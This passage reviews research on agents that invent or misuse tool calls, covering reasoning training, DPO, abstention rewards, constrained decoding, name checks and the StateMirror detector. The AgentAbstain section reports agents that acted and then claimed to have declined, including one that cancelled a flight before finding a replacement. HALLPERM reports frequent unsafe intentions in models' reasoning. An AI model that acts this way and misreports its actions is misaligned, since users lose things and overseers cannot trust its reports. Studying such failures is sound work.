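Yin and colleagues tried two fixes on the model they had trained to reason. One was to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to use any tools it had not been given. The other was preference training with DPO, which favoured responses where the model admitted that a tool was missing over ones where it invented a result, and responses where it used an available tool over ones where it refused.

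| Qwen2.5-7B | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| with the extra instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| with DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The instruction helped with only about eight of the 296 no-tool requests. DPO helped much more, but the reward dropped by 0.11.

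The DPO version is better at the task than the original model, but it hallucinated 1.6 times as often on the no-tool requests. It kept about half of the reward that the earlier training had added (0.12 of 0.23) and reversed about 62% of the rise in hallucinations on each test. A developer who wanted a model that reports when it has no tool would do better with the original, and one who cared only about completing tasks would leave out the DPO.

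For comparison, randomly sending 52% of requests to the reasoning model and the rest to the original would earn the same average reward as DPO, 0.34. This would produce hallucinations on 64% of the no-tool requests and 78% of the irrelevant-tool ones. DPO's rates were about eight and seven points lower, so it did more than partly undo the earlier training, but not much more.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

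Yin and colleagues state in their abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". They base this on two remedies tried on one model. The prompt instruction barely reduced hallucination, so the claim depends on a single DPO experiment. They did not vary the strength of the DPO or the mix of its examples, and they acknowledge that other approaches, such as different rewards, remain untested.

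Some of the lost reward may be due to forgetting rather than honesty, because further training of any kind can make a model forget some of what it learned before. Training a control model with DPO on unrelated pairs would show how much reward is lost to forgetting. Training on SynTool tasks again after the DPO might recover some of the loss.

Another possible remedy is to train the model on supervised examples of declining before preference training. In Xu and colleagues' Relign experiments, preference training alone reduced Llama's hallucination rate by less than five points, and the large improvement needed the supervised examples first. Yin and colleagues skipped that stage. But Relign's models had not been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so nobody knows whether using both stages would have worked for the ReCall model.

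Reinforcement learning does not always increase hallucinations. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented calls fell from about 8% after supervised fine-tuning to under 1% after GRPO. Its prompt lists every valid tool name at each step, and the system returns an error when the model writes an unknown one. About 5% of the supervised examples show a model recovering from an invented name. The results don't separate the effect of training from the effects of the tool list and the error messages, and they don't cover requests that no tool can serve.

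The experiments in *The Reasoning Trap* therefore support the narrower claim that training a model to reason can make it much worse at recognising when a tool is missing, and that repairing this afterwards with preference training may have serious drawbacks.

### Rewarding an honest refusal

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the problem begins with the reward. On GSM8K, a correct number earns a point and everything else earns nothing, including "I don't know". A guess is sometimes right, so training on these scores favours guessing over declining.

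Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight answers, of which one is correct, six are wrong guesses and one declines. If a correct answer scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 1/8. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.875 (before any division by the standard deviation) and the other seven get −0.125 each, so training discourages declining as much as guessing wrong. If declining scored 0.3 instead, the average would be 0.1625. The answer that declined would get +0.1375 and each wrong guess −0.1625, so the model would become more likely to decline.

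The size of the reward determines when a model should attempt an answer. Guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

*p*\* = (reward for declining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer).

If a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining, answering has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above 0.3. This threshold rises to 0.5 if a wrong answer loses a point and declining earns nothing. A developer might set it much higher for an agent that makes payments. Ravikumar calls for calibrated abstention, in which a model's confidence matches how often it is right and the model declines when that confidence falls below the threshold.

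The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues used the same reward with and without the reasoning step, and neither version earned anything for declining. Yet the version with reasoning hallucinated on 90.2% of the no-tool requests, compared with 41.4% for the version without it. The missing reward may explain why both became worse, but something else must explain the difference. The version with reasoning may have adapted more fully to the reward, as its higher task score suggests.

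A reward for declining would also require some training tasks with missing tools, as in Relign. Every SynTool task can be solved with the tools provided, so declining is never the right response, and rewarding it there would mainly teach the model to give up on hard tasks.

Researchers have begun to build such rewards, mostly outside tool use. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an action that ends a model's reasoning at once and earns a fixed reward. Developers can adjust this reward to make the model decline more or less often. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) deals with calls that are possible but unnecessary. Its training includes attempts without tools and penalises needless calls, and this combination gave a better balance between accuracy and efficiency. Without the penalties, calls rose sharply on question-answering tasks. Removing the initial supervised fine-tuning did the most harm,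 which again suggests that a model needs examples before rewards can refine its behaviour.

Ravikumar's main proposal concerns benchmarks, because developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores. Most leading benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Ravikumar rescored some old models on a set of short factual questions, deducting a point for each error. GPT-4o, which answered almost everything, fell from second to sixth among eight models. Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, moved ahead of it. A model that always declined would have beaten them all, so a benchmark that deducts points for errors also has to report how often each model attempts an answer.

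### Reasoning models and unreliable tools

Noisy tool results are a related problem for reasoning models, which may reason from false information they should distrust. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks with confusing users or unreliable tools. The tools failed, left out data, or returned false or irrelevant information, but every task remained solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average.

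Wang and colleagues report that models with thinking were less robust than those without it in most scenarios. They conclude from the models' written reasoning that reasoning models often mistake noise for an important signal and build a plausible explanation around it. The model that decided sensor calibration would help with a route made a similar mistake.

However, the two groups in this comparison contain different models. The results also include seven models tested with thinking both on and off, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows their success rates on τ², the customer-service benchmark, with reliable and noisy tools.

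| Model | Thinking off | Drop | Thinking on | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 → 0.31 | 45% | 0.58 → 0.31 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 → 0.37 | 37% | 0.60 → 0.37 | 38% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 32% | 0.70 → 0.49 | 30% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.74 → 0.48 | 35% | 0.75 → 0.56 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 → 0.41 | 37% | 0.69 → 0.46 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 → 0.48 | 32% | 0.73 → 0.57 | 22% |
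| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 → 0.34 | 40% | 0.87 → 0.56 | 36% |

With thinking on, five of the seven lost a smaller share of their success to noisy tools, and all seven did at least as well with those tools as they had with thinking off. On the search tasks, however, thinking made the drop larger for three of the seven. These pairs don't show that reasoning usually makes an agent less robust, though it may sometimes lead a model to explain away noise. They measure whether a model finishes a solvable task, which is little evidence of whether it would decline an impossible one.

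Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), reasoning made three Qwen models worse at finding the right tools in a large collection. The F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary selections, fell from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B and by about 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about a simulated world, without tool calls. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both without reasoning and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with the maximum budget, and most of the increase came from questions about cause and effect. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucinations in reasoning models than in others, but a larger reasoning budget did not increase them. The way developers train a model to reason may therefore matter more than how long it reasons.

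### What frontier models do when a tool is missing

A more capable model can be much better at telling users that it lacks a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that require an unavailable tool, such as a shell or a database. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier models often invented both a call and its result, while Mythos Preview told the user that it had no such tool and offered an alternative.

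That suggests the trade-off is avoidable, although it is unclear from the notes which part of the training made the difference. Progress has also been uneven, since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous ones. On factual questions without search, however, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

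*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the drawbacks of declining. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini handled 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for abstention, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%. Across all models and types of task, models that were better at acting tended to be slightly worse at abstaining, with a correlation of −0.25. This accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so skill at acting is a poor predictor of whether a model will abstain when it should.

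Liu and colleagues also found that, of the reasons to abstain, a missing tool is the easiest to recognise. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model handled correctly. The figures in brackets show how often the model abstained when it should have, counting only the pairs in which it completed the other task.

| Model | Missing tool | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 (100.0) | 69.4 (76.1) |
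| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1 (100.0) | 57.9 (67.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 (100.0) | 55.3 (73.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4 (77.8) | 60.5 (71.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6 (57.2) | 51.6 (56.3) |

Each type of task has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences mean little. But three of these models abstained every time a tool was missing from a task they could otherwise do. The failure that Yin and colleagues provoked in a small model can therefore be avoided, at least in this setting. The same three models do worse when information is missing, probably because a guessed value still produces a valid call.

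Models were no more careful when an action would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of these cases and in 61.8% of those that required only a report. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that cancels a flight before checking for a replacement, finds none, and reports the problem only after the traveller has lost the seat.

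## Restricting calls to tools that exist

An application has the list of tools it offers the model, so it can enforce that list itself instead of relying on the model's training. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a tool name that is not on the list. Alternatively, the application can let the model write freely, then reject any unknown name and return an error. Either method can keep calls to nonexistent tools from running, but the model may call an unsuitable tool from the list instead.

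### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for this that simplifies to

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if token *t* is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

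where *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for the token and *Z* is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

The allowed tokens depend on the text so far. If the tool list contains `get_weather` and `get_timezone` and the model has written `get_`, it can continue only with `weather` or `timezone`, so it cannot produce `get_forecast`. The schema then restricts the arguments in the same way.

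### How an invented call becomes a wrong one

Suppose a user asks about the weather and the only available tool is a calculator, so the model should make no call. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to calling a weather tool that doesn't exist, 0.3 to calling the calculator and 0.1 to making no call. Blocking the weather tool leaves a total probability of *Z* = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the probability of calling the calculator rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the probability of making no call rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

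| Outcome | Original probability | Blocked, with a no-call option | Blocked, without a no-call option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent weather tool | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant calculator | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| No call | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The most likely outcome is now a call to a real tool that doesn't fit the task, rather than a call to an invented tool. This also counts as a hallucinated call, so the total probability of one falls only from 0.9 to 0.75. Without a no-call option, it rises to 1. A call to the wrong tool may also be harder to notice, because the calculator runs and returns a number, while a call to a missing tool normally causes an error.

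Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. The new probability is the old one divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step, and no *Z* is greater than 1. In the example, the probability of the correct response rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If the correct response is to make no call and the constraint rules that out, the proof no longer applies and the probability of a correct response is zero.

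Blocking a missing tool can also shift its probability to a real tool whose name starts the same way. Suppose the list also has a `get_timezone` tool, and the model gives 0.59 to the absent `get_weather`, 0.01 to `get_timezone`, 0.3 to the calculator and 0.1 to no call. The mask allows the opening `get_`, which has a probability of 0.6, because a real tool starts that way. It then blocks `weather`, which leaves `timezone` as the only continuation, so the time zone tool gets the full 0.6 while no call stays at 0.1. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe this kind of masking as myopic, because it blocks tokens that would immediately break the format but doesn't account for where the remaining tokens lead.

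### Leaving room to decline

The main providers let developers choose whether the model may decline to make a call. By default, OpenAI lets the model make zero, one or several calls, while its "required" setting forces at least one. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes a "validated" mode, in which the model writes either ordinary text or a call that follows the schema, and an "any" mode, in which it must always make a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends combining Anthropic's "any" setting with strict schemas to guarantee a call with valid inputs. If a user asks about the weather and the only tool is a calculator, that combination would guarantee a valid but useless call to the calculator.

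Forcing a call makes sense when every request needs one. Otherwise, a developer who has to force a call could add a tool such as `no_suitable_tool`, which only reports that no tool fits. Relign's `ChangeTools` action has the same purpose, although Relign also trains the model to use it.

Models similarly need a way to leave an argument empty. OpenAI's strict mode requires developers to mark every argument as required, but they can make one optional in practice by allowing it to be `null`. If `location` accepts only text and the user hasn't named a city, a model that has begun the call has to write something, and the schema would accept a guess such as "New York". If the schema also accepts `null`, the model can pass that instead and the application can ask the user for the city.

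### What strict schemas guarantee

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool's name is valid and that the arguments match the schema. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the model will write 2 and not "two". OpenAI says that calls in strict mode reliably follow the schema, while ordinary calls follow it only on a best-effort basis. OpenAI's help page describes the guarantee in terms of the arguments, and a code sample in its developer guide still raises an error for an unknown function name. That check takes almost no work, so it is worth keeping in strict mode too.

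The guarantees have exceptions, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several:

- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit, the output may not match the schema.
- A value chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters.
- The schema cannot enforce numerical ranges or text lengths. Anthropic's software kits move such limits into the argument's description, and some of them check the response afterwards.
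- A request can include at most 20 strict tools, so an agent with a longer list has to leave some of them unprotected.

Developers can sometimes avoid these limits. For example, Anthropic's sample flight search lists the numbers 1 to 10 as the permitted passenger counts instead of setting a range.

Developers using OpenAI's models may also have strict mode off without realising it. If they omit the setting, the company's newer interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one. If it can't, it falls back to best effort, and the response shows that strict mode is off. The older Chat Completions interface is not strict by default.

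### The effect on accuracy

Format constraints could make a model less accurate, but the 2026 evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. The models answered freely, in a requested format such as JSON (a common way of writing structured data), and in a requested format with constrained decoding. For the six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Letting a model reason freely before it formatted its answer recovered most of the loss.

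The newer closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored on average 1.6 and 4.3 points higher with JSON enforced than with free-form answers. The losses seen in open models are therefore a poor guide to how enforcing JSON would affect current commercial models.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcing JSON in the decoder affected accuracy more than asking for it. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%.

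Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite for eleven open models. When they kept the prompt and expected format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. In one test, six Qwen models wrote out their reasoning and a separate, larger Qwen model extracted the answers from it. Constraining the larger model's output to the expected format and valid answers raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

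The difference may depend on whether the constraint covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes the reasoning is fixed, and they accept that constraining the reasoning can do harm. Llama's performance may have dropped so much because the grammar disrupted its reasoning, though Verma did not test this explanation. A tool call is usually short, and the model can reason before writing one, so constraining only the call should do less harm.

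Verma also tested tool calls directly, using BFCL. The figures in the table are percentages. Where there are two, the first is for free generation and the second is for an enforced schema.

| Model | Valid format | Correct tool and arguments | Abstains when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 100 | 55.5 → 55.5 | 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 → 100 | 54.5 → 54.5 | 46.0 |

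Llama lost 25 points on mathematics but none here. Over the 200 trials in each category (40 requests in each of five runs), the schema made 31 more of Qwen's calls readable but only 11 more correct. Verma thinks these 11 were probably right in substance even without the schema, but in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

Mistral's calls were all in a valid format, but it made a call in more than half of the cases where no tool fitted. Verma gives only one abstention figure per model, so the results don't show whether enforcing the schema changed how often a model abstained.

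Constrained decoding also slows generation. On a current version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it reduced tokens per second by about 5% to 21%. Anthropic says the first request with a new schema takes longer because its system has to compile the schema into a grammar.

### Rejecting unknown names afterwards

A list check compares the tool name in a finished call with the names of the available tools. If the name isn't listed, the application returns an error to the model instead of running the call. The check takes only a few lines of code and works with any model, even if the provider doesn't offer strict mode. It adds a model request only when a call fails the check.

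The error message matters because it gives the model new information. If the application just sampled again until it got a valid outcome, without returning an error, the calculator's probability in the example above would be 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6² × 0.3 + … = 0.75, the same as with constrained decoding. When told that the weather tool doesn't exist, the model may become more likely to make no call.

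*Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent* (Akash and Gupta, ICML 2026 workshop) measured how often models call nonexistent tools. Five Anthropic models released over eleven months made 2,599 calls, none of them to a nonexistent tool. This result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.115%, or about one call in 870. At that upper limit, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would invent a tool in about 6% of tasks.

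The Qwen3 models did call missing tools, but the rate didn't rise or fall steadily with size. It was 0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 1.87% at 14 billion and 0% again at 32 billion. Only 14 of the 973 calls in the pooled Qwen3 results were to missing tools, so some of the variation between sizes could be chance.

These figures cover only names that don't exist. A wrong tool that is on the list would pass a name check.

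Akash and Gupta propose Registry-Visible Reprompting, which requires no further training of the model. A program between the model and the tools checks each proposed call against the registry, the list of currently available tools. If the tool is missing, the program prompts the model once more with a structured `tool_not_found` message.

With this check, the Qwen3 models' calls to nonexistent tools fell from 14 of 973 to 0 of 945. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials, but the true rate with the check could still be as high as about 0.3%. The count doesn't measure whether the model then chose the right tool, which matters more to the user once the application has blocked the invented call.

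The message may not need to list the available tools. Akash and Gupta tried a version without the list on Qwen3-8B and again found no calls to missing tools, this time among 253 calls. They conclude that the message helps because of its structured form, and that developers can keep the names of internal tools private. But if Qwen3-8B invented tools at the pooled rate of 1.4%, it would make only three or four such calls in 253 on average, even without a check. A test of this size would not reveal a small difference between the two messages.

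The check had nothing to correct in the Anthropic models' calls, and the share of tasks that passed a strict test fell slightly in a sample of 60. Akash and Gupta therefore recommend the check only for models that invent tools. But with so few tasks and no invented calls to reject, the fall could easily be chance. A plain list check that leaves valid calls unchanged should be safe for any model.

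### ToolRLA's three layers

*ToolRLA* describes an assistant for financial advisers, built on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 20 tools. The assistant has three defences against invented tool names: every prompt lists the valid tools, calling an unknown tool returns an error message that repeats the valid names, and about 5% of the supervised data consists of examples of recovery from an invented name.

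These layers and GRPO together cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%. The recovery examples were already part of the supervised training when the rate was 8%, so they alone cannot explain the fall.

GRPO probably contributed, because its reward heavily penalises invented names. The score for correctness is

name score × share of required tools called × accuracy of the arguments,

where the name score is 0 if the model has invented any tool and 1 otherwise. A single invented name therefore reduces the whole product to zero, however good the arguments are. When the score added the parts instead of multiplying them, tool errors of all kinds rose from 15% to 22%, and completed tasks fell from 88% to 80%.

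That ablation changes only the reward. No ablation removes the name check, the recovery examples or the list in the prompt, so it is unclear how much each layer contributes. The simplest test would be to turn off the name check in the finished system and count the invented calls again.

An analysis of 200 failed tasks attributes 18 of them (9%) to invented tool names and 78 to wrong argument values. The paper presents the 9% as a fall from the earlier 8%, but this compares a share of failed tasks with a share of calls. The source of the 200 failures is also unclear, since completing 91% of the benchmark's 500 tasks leaves only 45 failures. Even so, the 18 cases show that a name check can block a call without the task succeeding, because the model still has to find the right tool.

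### What a loose schema lets through

A call can use a real tool, match the schema exactly and still be dangerous. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with six tools, for a total of 768 cases. They measured how often a model used an argument absent from the tool's documentation, which might give the model powers nobody had granted, and how often its written reasoning expressed an unsafe intention.

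Unsafe intentions appeared in 65.95% of cases, but undocumented arguments appeared in only 0.78%. For the tools that run code and query a database, more than 80% of cases showed unsafe intentions but no model used an undocumented argument, so a check on argument names would not have flagged any of those calls.

Tools like these often take a single piece of text as input. If a database tool accepts any query, a request to look up one order and a command to delete every order both match its schema, so constrained decoding would allow either. The 65.95% figure measures what the models wrote about their intentions, not what the tools then did, so it is not a rate of harmful calls.

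A stricter system prompt barely helped. Undocumented arguments fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, a difference of at most three cases, while unsafe intentions rose from 64.6% to 67.3%.

Developers can reduce the danger by designing narrower tools. For example, a tool that looks up the status of one order could replace one that runs any database query. OpenAI advises developers to use fixed lists of values, to structure arguments so that invalid combinations are impossible, and not to ask the model for information the application already has. If a customer has already selected an order, the refund tool can take no arguments and the application can supply the order number, so the model cannot invent one. If the model has to supply the order number, the schema can enforce the right number of digits, but only a check against the database can show whether the order exists.

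## Checking a call against the live environment

Looking up an order number before issuing a refund is a pre-execution check. Such checks are easiest to build for coding agents, because most of what their calls depend on is in files that an ordinary program can read. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for calls that are well formed but assume something false, such as the existence of a missing file or package. The detector runs in milliseconds and doesn't use a language model. It made the agents cheaper to run but didn't increase the number of tasks they solved.

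### One false assumption is enough

Every call takes some conditions for granted. Running `python reproduce.py` assumes that Python is installed, that the file is in the current folder, and that every module it imports is available. If φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that a call *a* assumes, and ψ(*p*, *s*) tests whether condition *p* is true in the current state *s*, the false assumptions are

*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* in φ(*a*) such that ψ(*p*, *s*) = false}.

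The call is hallucinated if *H* contains at least one condition.

This definition does not depend on where the false assumption came from. An agent makes a hallucinated call whether it invents a file name or forgets that it deleted the file, although the second case would often count only as erroneous under the definitions used so far. The classification can change over time, since the same call becomes valid once the agent creates the missing file.

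### How common these calls are

Shan and colleagues first studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on bugs from real Python projects. The runs contained 120,801 calls. A program picked out likely failures, and human annotators then confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls (7.9%). At least one hallucinated call appeared in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the resolved ones.

Part of that difference comes from the length of the runs. Failed runs averaged 30 calls and resolved runs 16, so failed runs had more chances to go wrong. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for resolved runs.

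| What the call wrongly assumed | Share of hallucinated calls |
|---|---|
| A file or path given to the editor | 36.2% |
| Another file, path or working folder | 7.2% |
| A Python module or package | 24.5% |
| A name or function in Python code | 17.5% |
| A tool's arguments or the editor's state | 14.7% |
| A dependency or software version | 0.04% |

Files and Python names together make up over 85% of the cases, and a program can look up both. Other agents show a similar pattern. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of realistic tasks, missing paths and other resources caused 59.5% of failed file calls and 27.3% of failed shell calls. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examined agents that build financial models and found 2,009 errors in 23,186 calls. Of these errors, 1,350 were Python errors and only eight were calls to nonexistent tools, so a check on tool names would have caught very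 few.

To measure the effect of failed commands, Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with one. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran the intended command successfully, after a median of 3 steps and 22.4K tokens. In the other 30.3%, it never did, and it continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The bad call may not have caused all of those failures, since an agent that can't get its script to run may be struggling with the task anyway.

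These losses exclude about half of the hallucinated calls, the 4,880 that the harness (the program that runs the agent's calls) rejected immediately, where an earlier check would save little. The runs also come from a collection released in 2024. When the researchers later ran SWE-agent with the newer Qwen3.8, StateMirror gave 50 warnings in 3,829 calls (1.3%). The detector misses some cases, but the true rate was probably still far below 7.9%.

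### From `env` to a warning

One of the published examples is a call that imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. Suppose the module is `config.py` and the import is in `reproduce.py`, a script that the agent wants to run. StateMirror handles the call in four stages:

1. **Normalise.** It converts the call into a standard record of the action, working folder, arguments, shell command and Python code. Because `python reproduce.py` runs a script, StateMirror also reads the script's source code into the record.
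2. **Extract conditions.** It parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and finds the line `from config import env`. This gives two conditions, `importable(config)` and `symbol_defined(config, env)`. The command itself adds a third, that `reproduce.py` exists.
3. **Probe.** It checks each condition by reading the workspace, without running the script or changing anything. The script and the module both exist. The module defines `Env` but not `env`, and Python treats these as different names, so the second condition is false.
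4. **Report.** It returns a warning that names the false condition, and the model can correct the import before Python raises an error.

The conditions depend on what the call does. Reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one normally requires only its parent folder. In another published case, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 for "ClassDef". The search tool expects a file name after the search term, so StateMirror looked for a file named `100` and found none. A schema that accepts any text as a file name would have allowed this call.

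### Why uncertain cases pass

Some conditions can't be settled by reading files, for example because a script may build a module's name while it runs. StateMirror leaves these conditions out. If a probe gives no clear answer, StateMirror lets the condition pass and records the uncertainty.

Blocking a good call can be worse than missing a bad one. If the detector misses a bad call, the call usually fails and the agent gets the same error message it would have got without the detector. If the detector blocks a good call, it creates a new problem, and the agent may start "correcting" an approach that was right. For a tool that moves money, missing a bad call would be more serious because the call might succeed.

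More thorough checking can increase false alarms. When StateMirror followed imports two levels deeper, it caught eight more hallucinated calls but wrongly flagged eleven more valid ones. Even a false condition doesn't always justify blocking a call, because agents sometimes run a command to find out what is missing. In its blocking mode, StateMirror therefore stops a call only if the false condition is one the call requires, such as the existence of a file it needs to read.

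Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents*, applied a similar approach to shell commands. (The paper shares only its main title with the one by Gui and colleagues.) Two checks test whether a command has valid syntax and whether its program is installed. On 9,930 commands, they caught half of the invalid ones with no false alarms. A third check, which compares a command's options with the program's help text, raised the share caught to 95.8% but wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid commands, because the help text was sometimes incomplete or hard to parse. Letting one ambiguous kind of option pass reduced the false alarms to 7.0% without missing more invalid commands, but only because none of the artificial errors in the test used that kind of option. Althoubi suggests that the first two checks should block a command and the third should only warn.

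### What the detector catches and misses

The main test used 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Of these, 1,401 were hallucinated. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were right and recall is the share of hallucinated calls that the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.50 ms |
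| Flagging every extracted condition without probing | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.73 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.51 s |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.80 s |

The recall follows from the other two scores. Since F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall,

*R* = F1 × *P* / (2*P* − F1) = (0.817 × 0.940) / (1.880 − 0.817) ≈ 0.72.

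StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 hallucinated calls and missed 390. It got the state itself wrong in only 13 of the misses. In 288 others, it failed to extract the condition from the code or command, or to reconstruct the file it needed. Typical causes were a path hidden in a library function's arguments, an unusual command-line option, or a test file missing from the reconstructed workspace. It caught only one of the 13 hallucinated calls that involved the wider computing environment.

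More than half of the calls in this test were hallucinated, so a rule that flagged every call would have an F1 score of 0.717, higher than the scores of all three language models. StateMirror's lead over that rule is much smaller than its lead over the models, which worked from a summary of the code and couldn't inspect the workspace.

The mix of calls affects precision too. StateMirror wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 other calls, or 5.8%. At that rate in ordinary use, where perhaps 8% of calls are hallucinated, about half of its warnings would be wrong. But those 1,107 calls were unusually difficult, because the researchers had picked ones that looked like failures. In the live run with Qwen3.8, 46 of the 50 flagged calls failed immediately, so false alarms seem to be rare in practice.

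Recall fell to 0.532 on hallucinated calls from resolved runs. Many of these calls depended on temporary files or on properties of objects that exist only while the program runs.

### What the warnings saved

Shan and colleagues next gave agents StateMirror's warnings for 100 hallucinated calls, 25 from each of the four agents. The agents repaired 95 of them, meaning that they removed the original false assumption, but seven of the 95 new calls contained a different one. In four of the five failures, the agents replaced the missing name with a similar one that didn't exist either. The sample doesn't cover the calls that StateMirror misses. If agents repaired the same share of all the calls it catches, warnings would fix about 69% of all hallucinated calls (0.722 × 0.95).

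To measure the effect on whole tasks, the researchers took 475 Qwen3.8 runs and found 79 with a call that StateMirror would block. They replayed each of these runs up to that call, blocked it, and let the agent continue.

| Average per task | Warnings only logged | Bad calls blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805.0K | 709.9K | −11.8% |
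| Tasks resolved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | none |

These savings apply only to runs with a blocked call. Averaged over all 475 runs, they come to about 19 seconds and 16,000 tokens per run. An agent's path also varies by chance, and Shan and colleagues give no margin of error for the savings. With 79 tasks, equal totals of resolved tasks don't rule out a small gain or loss.

### Why cheaper runs solved no more tasks

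Most agents would have recovered without the detector. Python's error message also includes the name of the missing module or symbol, so the warning mainly gives agents similar information sooner. The average saving of 3.4 steps is close to the median of 3 steps that agents took to recover in the earlier study. Extra steps help only if an agent is about to run out of them, and the average run used 56 of the 100 steps allowed.

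Failed runs often go wrong for reasons that this kind of check can't detect. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents in a terminal and looked for the error that decided each failure. This was a false premise about the task or environment in 30.7% of failed runs, a lack of knowledge in 24.0%, and an ignored requirement in 14.9%. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so recovering from errors mattered more than avoiding them.

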